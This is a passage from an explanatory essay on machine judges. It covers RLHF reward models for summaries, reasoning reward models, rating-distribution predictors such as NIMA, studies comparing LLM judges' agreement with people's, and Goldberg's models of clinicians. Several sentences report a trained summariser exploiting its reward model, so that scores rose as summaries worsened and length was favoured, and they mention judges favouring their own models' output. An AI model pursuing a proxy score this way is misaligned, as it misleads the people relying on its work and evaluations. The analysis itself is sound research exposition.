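A large network can memorise the pairs it trains on, so its accuracy on those pairs is little evidence that it has learned the standard. The researchers therefore tested the reward model on pairs they had kept out of training. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy on these pairs by only about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. They also swapped the people in some summaries, so that whoever did something now had it done to them. The larger of their two main reward models scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

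**Training the writer.** Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model that writes the summaries, using this reward:

reward = r − β ln(p_new ÷ p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the summary's probability under the model in training, p_start is its probability under the original model, and β sets how much the difference matters. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If training has made a summary a thousand times more likely, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.35, so a summary that scores 2 gets a reward of 1.65.

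The penalty discourages the writer from drifting far from its starting point. The reward model learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its scores become unreliable for text unlike them. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too far, the summaries got worse while their scores kept rising. The penalty also keeps the writer from settling on one way of summarising everything.

In the main comparison, labelers preferred summaries by the model trained on people's choices to the post writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those writers, the figure was 43%. Reddit users' hasty summaries aren't a high standard, but the larger model had learned from the same summaries and still did worse. People's choices must therefore have taught the smaller model something it couldn't get by imitation.

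### Judges that write out their reasons

Developers still trained reward models on choices in 2025 and 2026, but many of the newer ones are reasoning reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a family of these models that draw up criteria for each request and then judge the answers by those criteria. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek similarly trained its own model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write principles for each case.

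Training rewards the judge for agreeing with people's choices. The judge reads two answers, writes its reasons and names a winner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for instance, it earns a reward of 1 if its winner matches the recorded verdict and 0 if it doesn't. After many pairs, it produces more of the kind of reasoning that tends to lead to the recorded verdict.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is good. A judge that picks the better function because its variable names are shorter gets the same reward as one that spotted the useless condition. Some researchers therefore use people's explanations as well. *RRC* (2026) trains its judges on 40,500 comparisons with feedback written by people, which serves as examples of the reasons a judge should give. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses people's written critiques for training, and a large language model writes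 reference rubrics for some of the training examples.

A verdict in words still has to be turned into a number before it can be used to train another model. One method, which *RRC* uses as a baseline, takes the probability the judge gave to the word naming the winner as the reward. If the judge named A with a probability of 0.73, A's reward is 0.73. A judge that is always nearly certain would be a problem, because its rewards would all be close to 0 or 1.

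It is not clear how much the written reasons help with matters of taste. *RM-R1* reports that its models match or beat other reward models, including commercial ones, on three public benchmarks. But such benchmarks often mix questions with right answers and questions of preference. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) separates the two. On one collection of human preferences, where chance is about 50%, the two versions of RM-R1 it tested scored 57.1%, and three other reasoning judges of similar size scored between 60% and 64%. All of these models are small by current standards. We can't judge whether 57% is poor without knowing the human ceiling for that collection.

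### Predicting the whole spread of ratings

A single score doesn't show how much people disagree. If half the visitors to a gallery give a photograph 1 out of 10 and the other half give it 10, its average is 5.5. A photograph that gets equal numbers of fives and sixes has the same average. Few people would call the two equally good, and a gallery might well want only the first.

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) at Google built a neural network that predicts the full spread of ratings people would give a photograph. They used about 255,000 photographs, each with about 200 ratings from 1 to 10, from a website where amateur photographers rate one another's contest entries. For each photograph, the network outputs ten numbers that add up to 1, the predicted share of people who would give each rating. The average rating and the amount of disagreement can be calculated from these numbers.

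Fitting such a judge takes a different loss. Suppose that everyone gave a photograph a 5. One prediction says that everyone will give it a 6, and another says that everyone will give it a 10. A loss that treated the ratings as ten unrelated labels would count both predictions as equally wrong. Talebi and Milanfar used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. In its simplest form, it makes the first prediction wrong by one step and the second by five. (They trained with a squared version, which is easier to optimise.)

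The judge predicted photographs' average ratings much better than it predicted how much people disagreed about them. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. It was 0.61 for the average ratings but only 0.22 for the spread of ratings.

More recent judges do this with language models that can also read images. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains one to complete the sentence "The quality of this image is" with one of five words, from "bad" to "excellent." An earlier method taught the model a single word for each image, according to its average rating. An image averaging 3.38 out of 5 was therefore "fair" and one averaging 3.49 was "good," though hardly anyone could tell them apart. The newer method instead gives each word a share, based on the average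 and spread of the image's ratings. For an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the shares are roughly 50% "fair," 40% "good," 7% "poor" and 3% "excellent."

The predicted spreads matched people's ratings much more closely than the earlier method's did. But this judge deals with technical faults such as blur and bad exposure, so its success doesn't show that a machine can predict disagreement about beauty.

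You et al. also replaced the five words with "car," "bus," "train," "plane" and "ship," and the judge still learned to rate images almost as well. It evidently learned its standard from the ratings and depended little on the words' meanings.

A newer method produces a spread of ratings without that training. *Undertone* (2026) prompts a general model to rate an image from 1 to 10 and records the probability the model gives to each number. However, the spread may show only how uncertain the model is about its own answer, not how much people would disagree.

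### What the choices leave out

All of these judges learn what particular people chose with the time, instructions and knowledge they had. The people Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds per pair, which is plenty of time to see whether a robot has fallen over. A maintainer who spent five seconds on the postage fix would never discover that its fourth condition can't take effect, so her choices couldn't teach a machine to penalise it.

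Giving raters instructions can help a machine learn from their choices. Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. The robot learned faster from these choices than from simulated choices based on the task's official score, apparently because standing up was a useful first step. But the reward model also learned the researchers' idea about standing, not only the raters' own judgement.

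The source of the ratings matters just as much. NIMA was trained on photographs from an English-language contest site, with votes cast between 2002 and 2012, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) concludes that these data probably reflect the tastes of western photographers. When Talebi and Milanfar used NIMA to choose settings for editing photographs, it tended to favour high contrast and sharpened detail, as the contest voters had. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for judging aesthetics that was trained on a wide mix of images, including posters, anime and everyday snapshots, because models with narrower training consistently failed on unfamiliar kinds of image.

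Sometimes nobody actually compared the two options. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses pairs of stories and infers which is better from Reddit votes, but people who voted for one story may never have seen the other.

A reward model can also learn to reward features that merely accompany quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for explaining reward models' scores, lists unnecessary length, formatting, a confident tone and prestige language among the features that may raise a score without making the answer much better.

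OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the trained models wrote summaries as long as the rules allowed. Some of this preference for length was reasonable, because the limit was only 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a longer summary can include more of the post. The labelers' instructions also put conciseness fifth in a list of six qualities, ordered roughly by importance. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the share of people who preferred their larger model's summaries to the post writers' own fell by about five percentage points, to around 65%.

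The reward model, however, favoured length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Across all the edits, people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. When the edit had made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Longer summaries had often won in the training pairs, and the Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the score predicts the winner, even if the score reflects length rather than quality.

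## Do machine judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other?

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with people about most edited summaries, but the overall figure hid its bias against shorter ones. Researchers usually test a machine judge by having it and people judge the same items, then comparing how often the machine agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If the two rates are equal, the machine has reached parity. Some machines have reached parity for some kinds of work, but a few of the most impressive figures mean very little.

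### Essays

In 1966, long before language models existed, the American educational psychologist Ellis Page described a program that marked students' essays. It measured features such as essay length and the number of commas, and weighted them to fit marks people had given. Page called these features "proxes" because they only approximated the qualities a teacher looks for. The program's marks correlated with a human marker's about as well as two human markers' marks correlated with each other.

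In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, to predict the marks people gave school essays. The best entries agreed with the human markers about as closely as the markers agreed with each other.

Les Perelman, who had run a writing programme at MIT, was unimpressed by automated essay scoring. He and a group of students built a generator that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, full of long words and elaborate sentences. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks, though a teacher would have noticed within a paragraph that they made no sense.

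The earlier agreement figures were correct, but they didn't show that the programs could read. Students who write well also tend to write more and use a wider vocabulary, so a program that measures length and vocabulary will usually agree with a teacher about ordinary essays. In the same way, the man Sibley imagined can't see that a vase is delicate but often guesses correctly. Perelman's essays had the vocabulary without the meaning, and the programs couldn't detect the difference.

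Language models can at least respond to what a sentence means. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) reports that GPT-4, marking short answers on a three-way scale, agreed with the reference marks more closely than expert raters agreed with each other. But short answers about a passage are much easier to mark than essays, because the passage either supports them or doesn't.

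### Questions with an answer

Machine judges do best where people rarely disagree with each other. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, grades each piece of work against a list of factual checks, such as whether a calculated value is within tolerance. Two people gave the same verdict on 99.8% of these checks, and the machine judge agreed with people on 96.2%.

The machine disagreed with people on 3.8% of the checks and another person disagreed on 0.2%, so the machine disagreed about nineteen times as often. *MKA* presents the machine's agreement rate as 96.4% of the human rate, which makes the two sound nearly equal. The difference would barely affect the average score of a thousand answers, but it would matter a lot to someone whose one report the machine had wrongly failed.

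*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) seems to offer better evidence of parity. It compares machine and human grades for answers to questions about long chat histories. On a random sample of just under a hundred answers, the machine agreed with one human grader 92.9% of the time and with the other 90.6%, while the two graders agreed with each other 92.7% of the time. Agreement was lower on a larger set that included answers not chosen at random, at 87% and 88% between the machine and each grader and 86% between the two graders.

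### Chat answers

The best-known claim that machine judges match people concerns chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and had several chatbots answer them. Both people and GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 chose the same answer as a person 85% of the time, and two people chose the same answer 81% of the time.

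People agreed with each other 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time. If people disagree only through random slips, a perfect judge would agree with them 89% of the time, as calculated earlier, so GPT-4 is about halfway between an ordinary rater and a perfect judge. If people disagree only on questions where they choose at random or split into two equal camps, no judge could be expected to agree with them more than 81% of the time. GPT-4's 85% therefore seems to show that at least some of the disagreement came from slips or minority opinions.

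The two percentages would be easier to compare if they covered the same pairs. Both leave out ties, but GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if its verdict changed. Leaving out ties therefore also removed the pairs on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts. The human raters didn't judge the pairs a second time, so their inconsistent verdicts stayed in.

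With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (66% and 63% of the time). These figures are lower than those without ties, but guessing would also agree less often, about 33% of the time with three possible verdicts compared with 50% with two. Anyone who quotes "over 80%" should add that it applies to pairs where both judges had a clear preference.

A more recent study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used some of the same questions but asked for scores. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 25 items from MT-Bench, among other material. The study used the intraclass correlation to measure how well the students' average scores agreed with the models' average scores. When items were scored from 0 to 5, the correlation was 0.52. The students' average had a reliability of 0.90, which is roughly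 how well it would agree with the average of another twelve students.

That is far from parity. The two averages were typically less than half a point apart, so the models' scores weren't wildly off. But the answers were all fairly similar in quality, so an error of half a point is enough to change their order. A model may therefore be quite good at choosing the better of two answers when the difference is clear, but poor at scoring 25 decent answers on a scale. Most of the six models were already dated when the study appeared, and 25 items is a small sample.

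### Twenty collections at once

A judge that does well on chat may do badly elsewhere. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested eleven models on 20 existing collections of human ratings, with more than 70,000 items in total. They call the set JUDGE-BENCH. These are some of the rank correlations for GPT-4o, which had the highest average on graded ratings:

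| What people rated | GPT-4o with the pooled raters | A single rater with the pooled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes written by programs | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in telephone conversations | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Translations from English to German | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies by chatbots with an assigned personality | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o did better than a typical rater on recipes, about as well on news summaries, and far worse on the chatbots. The comparison slightly favours the human raters, because each rater's own scores are part of the pool and GPT-4o's aren't. With only three raters, which was typical, that advantage could be sizeable, but it can't explain a gap as wide as the one on the chatbots, 0.22 against 0.61.

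All the models agreed poorly with people about how engaging a text was. They agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards, but they call this speculative. The models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is a problem because developers mostly use them to judge machine-written text.

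### Specialist work

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested the difference between experts and other people more directly in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions a client might ask about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two older models answer each one. Ten dietitians judged which diet answers were better, ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers, and GPT-4 judged both.

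| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 agrees with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, agrees with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agrees with lay users | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts 7 to 12 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. If the experts' disagreements were random slips, a perfect judge would have matched them about 85% of the time in dietetics and 83% in mental health, which would put GPT-4 even further below the best possible result. Telling it to act as an expert helped very little.

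The written reasons show where GPT-4 and the psychologists disagreed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like this and praised answers for following the request. It also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the psychologists worried that too much detail would confuse or frighten a client. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%.

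GPT-4 agreed with lay users 80% of the time but with psychologists only 60% of the time, on the same answers and question. A company that had tested it only with lay users would not have discovered the lower agreement with psychologists.

OpenAI has made a similar comparison across many more jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. The tasks came from people with an average of 14 years' experience.

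Professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

The grader's agreement with the professionals was 65.7%, and the professionals' agreement with each other was 70.8%. A verdict scores 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost, and agreement is one minus the difference between two scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. A grader that always answered "tie" would therefore score at least 50%. The professionals are about 21 points above 50% and the grader about 16, so the grader's improvement over always answering "tie" is at most about three quarters of the professionals'.

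The grader agreed less with professionals about work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own output. Both figures were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's. People and graders will probably both find the comparisons harder as models improve. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't assess reliably. Three were software tasks that needed programming languages it couldn't run. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

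Studies from 2026 found similar results. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), both people and a model marked answers to business cases. The model's mark was within ten percentage points of a person's 40% of the time, and two people's marks were that close 46.7% of the time. The model therefore agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other, but this is a low standard, since two people's marks were more than ten points apart over half the time.

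*SteuerLLM* (2026) shows how a machine can appear to agree with people much better than they agree with each other. Three graders with a background in tax law scored statements about German tax. They agreed perfectly on only three out of 20, and their intraclass correlation was 0.37. But a model judge's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the graders' average. Leaving aside ties, Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.72 means the same order for about 86% of pairs.

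The two numbers are different statistics on different sets of statements, so they don't show that the machine was twice as good as the graders. The machine was also compared with the graders' average, which is easier to match than one grader's scores because averaging cancels out some of each grader's errors. A fair comparison would require measuring how well each grader matched the average of the others.

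Machine judges fail more clearly on literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time about which of two reviews was more useful overall, so the judgement wasn't entirely subjective. Two model judges from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension, even those where they often disagreed with the experts. *LitReview Arena* suggests that the models share a preference for fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the cited papers support the claims. If so, a developer can't fix the problem by having more models vote.

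Results for research ideas are harder to interpret. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that a specially trained model matched people's choice of the proposal likely to have more impact in 46 of 60 cases. GPT-5.1 matched their choice of the more original proposal in 43 of 60, or about 72%. Both figures exclude ties. Whether 72% is good depends on how often two researchers would agree about originality, which the NeurIPS experiments suggest is not very often.

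### Stories and jokes

Even professional writers often disagree about creative writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier studies. When experts applied pass-or-fail tests to 48 short stories, their kappa was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for pacing and 0.66 for theme. When seven joke writers rated how funny 80 texts were, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40. A machine that agrees only modestly with a novelist could therefore agree with them as well as another novelist does.

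Chakrabarty and colleagues, who devised the story tests, also gave them to the language models available in 2023. None of the models' verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

Those models are long out of date, but a comparison from August 2026 is hardly more encouraging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model judges' scores with people's scores for human-written stories. For surprise, the Kendall correlation was 0.01, so the models' scores were about as useful as a coin toss for predicting which of two stories readers would find more surprising. The correlations for seven dimensions were unlikely to be due to chance, but all of them were weak.

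Surprise may be an especially hard case because it depends on what a reader expected, and that depends on what she has read and how closely she was paying attention. Still, 0.01 is a poor result unless readers' own scores are almost unrelated to each other.

### How a high score can mislead

Suppose a machine gives every essay two marks less than a teacher does. Its marks correlate perfectly with hers, but the two never agree, and the machine fails students she would pass. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 54 models. Each model scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, as three people had done. The scores from 36 models correlated with the people's average score at 0.80 or higher.

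Han and colleagues then calculated each model's kappa with each of the three human raters, whose average kappa with each other was 0.80. They checked whether the model agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed among themselves. Only 27 models passed. GPT-4o, for example, failed with a kappa of 0.73, although its correlation was 0.82.

Four of the 27 models agreed with people noticeably more than people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues point out that such a model may be more reliable than any one person, or may be ignoring subtleties that people reasonably disagree about, and that agreement figures don't show which. The highest kappa was only 0.81, so the lead over people was tiny. The raters were also checking answers for accuracy, which probably leaves less room for reasonable disagreement than judging a short story.

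The rating scale can also affect agreement. When Li and colleagues combined all six kinds of material in their study, the agreement between the students and the models was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10, and 0.84 from 0 to 100. These differences are small, but the best scale varied by task. The 0 to 10 scale gave the highest agreement for the chat answers, though it gave the lowest overall.

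Combining the material did more to make the models look good. The combined figure of 0.85 includes tasks on which the models did very well, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, as well as chat answers at 0.52 and summaries at 0.58. Anyone who read only the combined figure would expect the models to judge summaries much better than they do.

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues at the company Chance AI, 2026) describes a test made of 250 pairs of posters, logos, book covers, technical diagrams and similar items. Three experts chose the better item in each pair. The researchers found that a program could score 95.6% without looking at the items, by always choosing the first one, because whoever put the pairs together had nearly always listed the better one first. A program that only searched the file names for telltale words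 would score 91.2%.

Wu and colleagues corrected the order before they tested any real models, so the models' scores don't come from this trick. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 94.8% and 97.2%. All five got perfect scores on books, brands and technology. But the three experts had also agreed on every pair in those categories, so the pairs were probably too easy to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. The researchers treat these categories as unmeasured.

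The models differed only on the visual pairs, such as posters and photographs, where they scored between 84% and 91%. The experts were unanimous on 77 of these 80 pairs, so any two of them agreed about 97.5% of the time on average. Models from 2026 therefore still fell short of people on the one category hard enough to be informative, though the size of the gap is uncertain with only 80 pairs and three experts.

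### Could a machine take one person's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for testing whether a machine could replace one member of a panel of, say, three reviewers. For each item, the test compares the machine with one reviewer and credits whichever comes closer to the remaining reviewers' verdicts, or both if they tie. It then repeats the comparison for every other reviewer.

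Suppose Priya, Tom, a third maintainer named Amina, and a machine all review the same 100 code changes. The test begins by comparing both Tom's reviews and the machine's with Priya's and Amina's.

| What happened | Changes | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Priya and Amina disagreed, so Tom and the machine each matched one of them | 20 | Both |
| Priya and Amina agreed, and Tom and the machine both matched them | 56 | Both |
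| Priya and Amina agreed, and neither Tom nor the machine matched them | 4 | Both |
| Priya and Amina agreed, and only the machine matched them | 6 | The machine |
| Priya and Amina agreed, and only Tom matched them | 14 | Tom |

Tom gets credit for 94 changes and the machine for 86. The machine can still pass, because the test makes an allowance for how much cheaper and faster a machine is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points when the machine is compared with experts. The machine therefore has to score above 74 by more than luck would explain, and with 100 changes, 86 is high enough. It passes the whole test if it does this against at least half of the panel, which here means two of the three maintainers.

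The test has an advantage over average agreement because it compares the machine and the person on the same items and against the same colleagues. The tax-law figures lack this comparison. The test also needs only a few people and perhaps a hundred items.

But a machine can pass this test even if it agrees with the panel less than a person does. On the 20 changes that separated Tom from the machine, Tom was closer to his colleagues 14 times, so the machine would have failed against him with no allowance. Passing with a 20-point allowance means the machine is good enough to be worth the savings. A project that wants a judge as good as Tom should set the allowance to zero. The test also takes the panel's opinion as the standard, so it can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares.

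### Where parity has been shown

Only some of these studies put a machine beside people on comparable terms. Their results fall roughly into three groups.

| Kind of work | Machine with people | People with each other | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about chat histories | 91–93% | 93% | Yes, in a small sample |
| Accuracy against a reference answer | Kappa up to 0.81 | Kappa 0.80 | Yes, for half of the models tested |
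| Choosing between chat answers | 85%, or 66% with ties | 81%, or 63% with ties | Yes |
| Detailed factual checks | 96.2% | 99.8% | Close |
| Marks for business cases, within ten points | 40% | 46.7% | Close |
| Professional work in 44 occupations | 65.7% | 70.8% | No |
| Advice on diet | 64–68% | 75% | No |
| Advice on mental health | 60–64% | 72% | No |
| Posters and photographs | 84–91% | 97.5% | No |

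Creative writing isn't in the table because Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their experts with models from 2023, but none of the later results suggests that models agree with people as often as people agree with each other.

Machines agree with people as often as people agree with each other mainly when there is a correct answer to check, or when the raters are choosing between everyday chat answers. When the raters are specialists, machines agree with them less often than they agree with each other. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, since GPT-4 judged the advice on diet and mental health and GPT-5 judged the professional work, and both have had several successors. However, the gap also appears in the 2026 results for posters, literature reviews and stories.

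None of these studies asked maintainers to review code alongside a machine. Priya's work resembles the tasks at both ends of the table. A machine could probably judge as well as she can whether the postage fix charges the right amount. Predicting whether next year's newcomer will understand the fourth condition is closer to the psychologists' task of predicting what a client will make of the advice, because it depends on knowing the people who will use it.

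## Can a machine judge be more accurate than the people it learned from?

Measuring a machine against people's agreement with each other treats people as the standard, but people make mistakes. A machine that learned only from their verdicts can make fewer, as a psychologist showed more than fifty years ago using formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copied

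Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' results on a personality questionnaire. The patients' hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

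The questionnaire gave 11 scores for each patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg multiplied every score by a weight and added up the results, choosing the weights that brought the totals closest to that psychologist's own ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses to choose the weights, so each formula was a copy of one person's way of judging, with no other source of information about psychosis.

In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it copied. In the other four, the psychologist was only very slightly better.

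| Correlation with the diagnoses | Psychologists | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 ratings, and a formula copying that average | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The gains were small, and even the best formula was far from reliable. But when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate than the people they learned from in 72% of the comparisons.

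Researchers already knew that a formula fitted to known outcomes could beat experts. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* cites Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which reviewed the evidence for this. In Goldberg's data, a simple formula of that kind reached 0.44. Goldberg's study was surprising because it showed that a formula could improve on an expert without being fitted to any known outcomes.

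In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgement tasks (249 in the published 2008 version) and almost 320,000 individual judgements. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers. Formulas that copied those people had an estimated correlation of 0.64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded from a later meta-analysis that such formulas are more accurate than both experts and novices.

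### Why the copy can beat the original

Goldberg's explanation is that human ratings are noisy. A clinician "has his days," when boredom or tiredness changes his ratings. These changes mostly cancel out in a formula fitted to hundreds of his ratings, so the formula keeps his usual way of weighing the scores without the noise.

The formula also drops any insight that a weighted sum can't express. A psychologist may have noticed, for example, that a high score on one scale matters only if another is low. Whether the copy beats the original depends on which was worth more, the noise it escaped or the insight it lost. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two:

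formula's accuracy = G × E

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

All four letters stand for correlations:

| | What it measures | Typical psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| G | How closely the psychologist's weighting of the 11 scores matches the best possible weighting | 0.68 |
| E | How well the best possible weighting predicts the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| S | How well a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings | 0.77 |
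| C | Whether the psychologist's departures from the weighted sum go in the right direction | 0.08 |

The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus about 0.05 from the second term, for a total of 0.29. (Goldberg measured 0.28. The difference comes from using rounded averages.) The typical psychologist lost 0.07 in accuracy by departing from their usual weights, and regained only 0.05 because some of those departures had good reasons.

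A person's inconsistency can lower their accuracy more than real insight raises it. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by a rule that combined size, shape and colour in a way no weighted sum could fully capture. By the end of training, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, while a weighted sum fitted to his judgements reached 0.89.

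The equation also explains why a formula that copied the average of all 29 psychologists didn't improve on it. Averaging had already cancelled most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove, and it lost some of the psychologists' insight. A formula is therefore a less laborious substitute for a panel. It needs one person to rate some of the patients, while a panel needs every member to rate all of them.

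Some of the formula's advantage that Karelaia and Hogarth report comes from the tasks in their collection. Many laboratory studies didn't report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which they considered reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the answers. If C is zero, the second term of the equation disappears, and the formula is at least as accurate as any judge whose weights have some predictive value. Judges did better outside the formula when they had to find the relevant information themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 in tasks where they received the information as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth think this suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had left out.

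Code review is a task of that sort, because Priya finds her own evidence as she reads instead of being given 11 scores. A formula fitted to her verdicts from line counts and complexity scores would be more consistent than she is, but it would miss the useless fourth condition every time. A machine that reads the code itself could in principle pick up what she noticed, so it might lose less of her insight. Goldberg's result doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends on how much of Priya's skill the machine copies.

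### What many raters know together

A machine can do better still if it learns from many people. A simpler version of the sum that Cortes and Lawrence used for review scores shows why:

rating = quality that all raters see + everything personal to this rater

If the shared quality has a variance of 1 and the personal part a variance of 3, one person's ratings correlate with the shared quality at √(1 ÷ (1 + 3)), or 0.5. Averaging the ratings of nine people leaves the shared part unchanged, because they all see the same quality, but their personal parts partly cancel, so the personal variance falls from 3 to 3/9. The correlation rises to √(1 ÷ (1 + 3/9)), or about 0.87.

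| Raters averaged | Variance of the personal part | Correlation with shared quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The NeurIPS reviewers were less noisy than this. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harshness, a single reviewer's score would correlate 0.71 with the quality that all reviewers saw, and the average of three reviewers' scores would correlate 0.87.

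A model can get the benefit of a panel even when only one person rates each item. Suppose a company has 9,000 functions and one person rates each. Some raters are tired and some dislike long names, but nothing in a function's code shows who will rate it or how they will feel that day. A model that predicts ratings from the code therefore can't learn these personal differences. Its best prediction is what an average rater would say about a function like this one, which is the shared quality. With enough examples, its scores could come close to that quality, even though the individual ratings it learned from correlate with it at only 0.5.

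In practice it falls short, because the examples run out or the model misses some of what raters respond to. The same arithmetic then shows how many people it is worth. If r is the model's correlation with the shared quality, it equals a panel of

n = 3r² ÷ (1 − r²)

raters, where the 3 is the variance of the personal part. A model that reaches 0.8 is worth about five people. It would also agree with each rater more than the raters agree with each other, since two raters in this example correlate at only 0.25 and the model would correlate with each of them at 0.4.

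The calculation treats everything personal as noise, though part of it may be considered preference.

### Readable code, plant-based burgers and sweet-sounding music

In an early example of a machine learning from a panel, Buse and Weimer trained a readability score for code on 120 people's ratings of how readable the code looked. They reported that it predicted such ratings better than a person does on average. But Scalabrino and colleagues found no significant correlation between the score and developers' understanding of code. A score that learns to reproduce people's impressions can therefore predict their ratings better than a person does and still be no use for predicting whether a newcomer will understand the code.

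Food companies often want to know people's impressions of a product. In *TASTEBENCH*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine could predict which of two plant-based products people would find more like the animal product it imitates, such as a beef burger or cow's-milk yogurt. They had more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 products by ordinary consumers. The tasters hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077). The median taster put a pair of products in the same order as the average of the other tasters 65.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

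On comparable pairs, the best machine judge scored 66.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60.4% to 71.6%, so the machine could be slightly worse than the median taster or clearly better. Averaging three tasters gave 68.5%, and averaging five gave 72.5%. When the researchers split the whole panel in half, agreement between the two halves' rankings was 82.5%, which they treat as the approximate ceiling.

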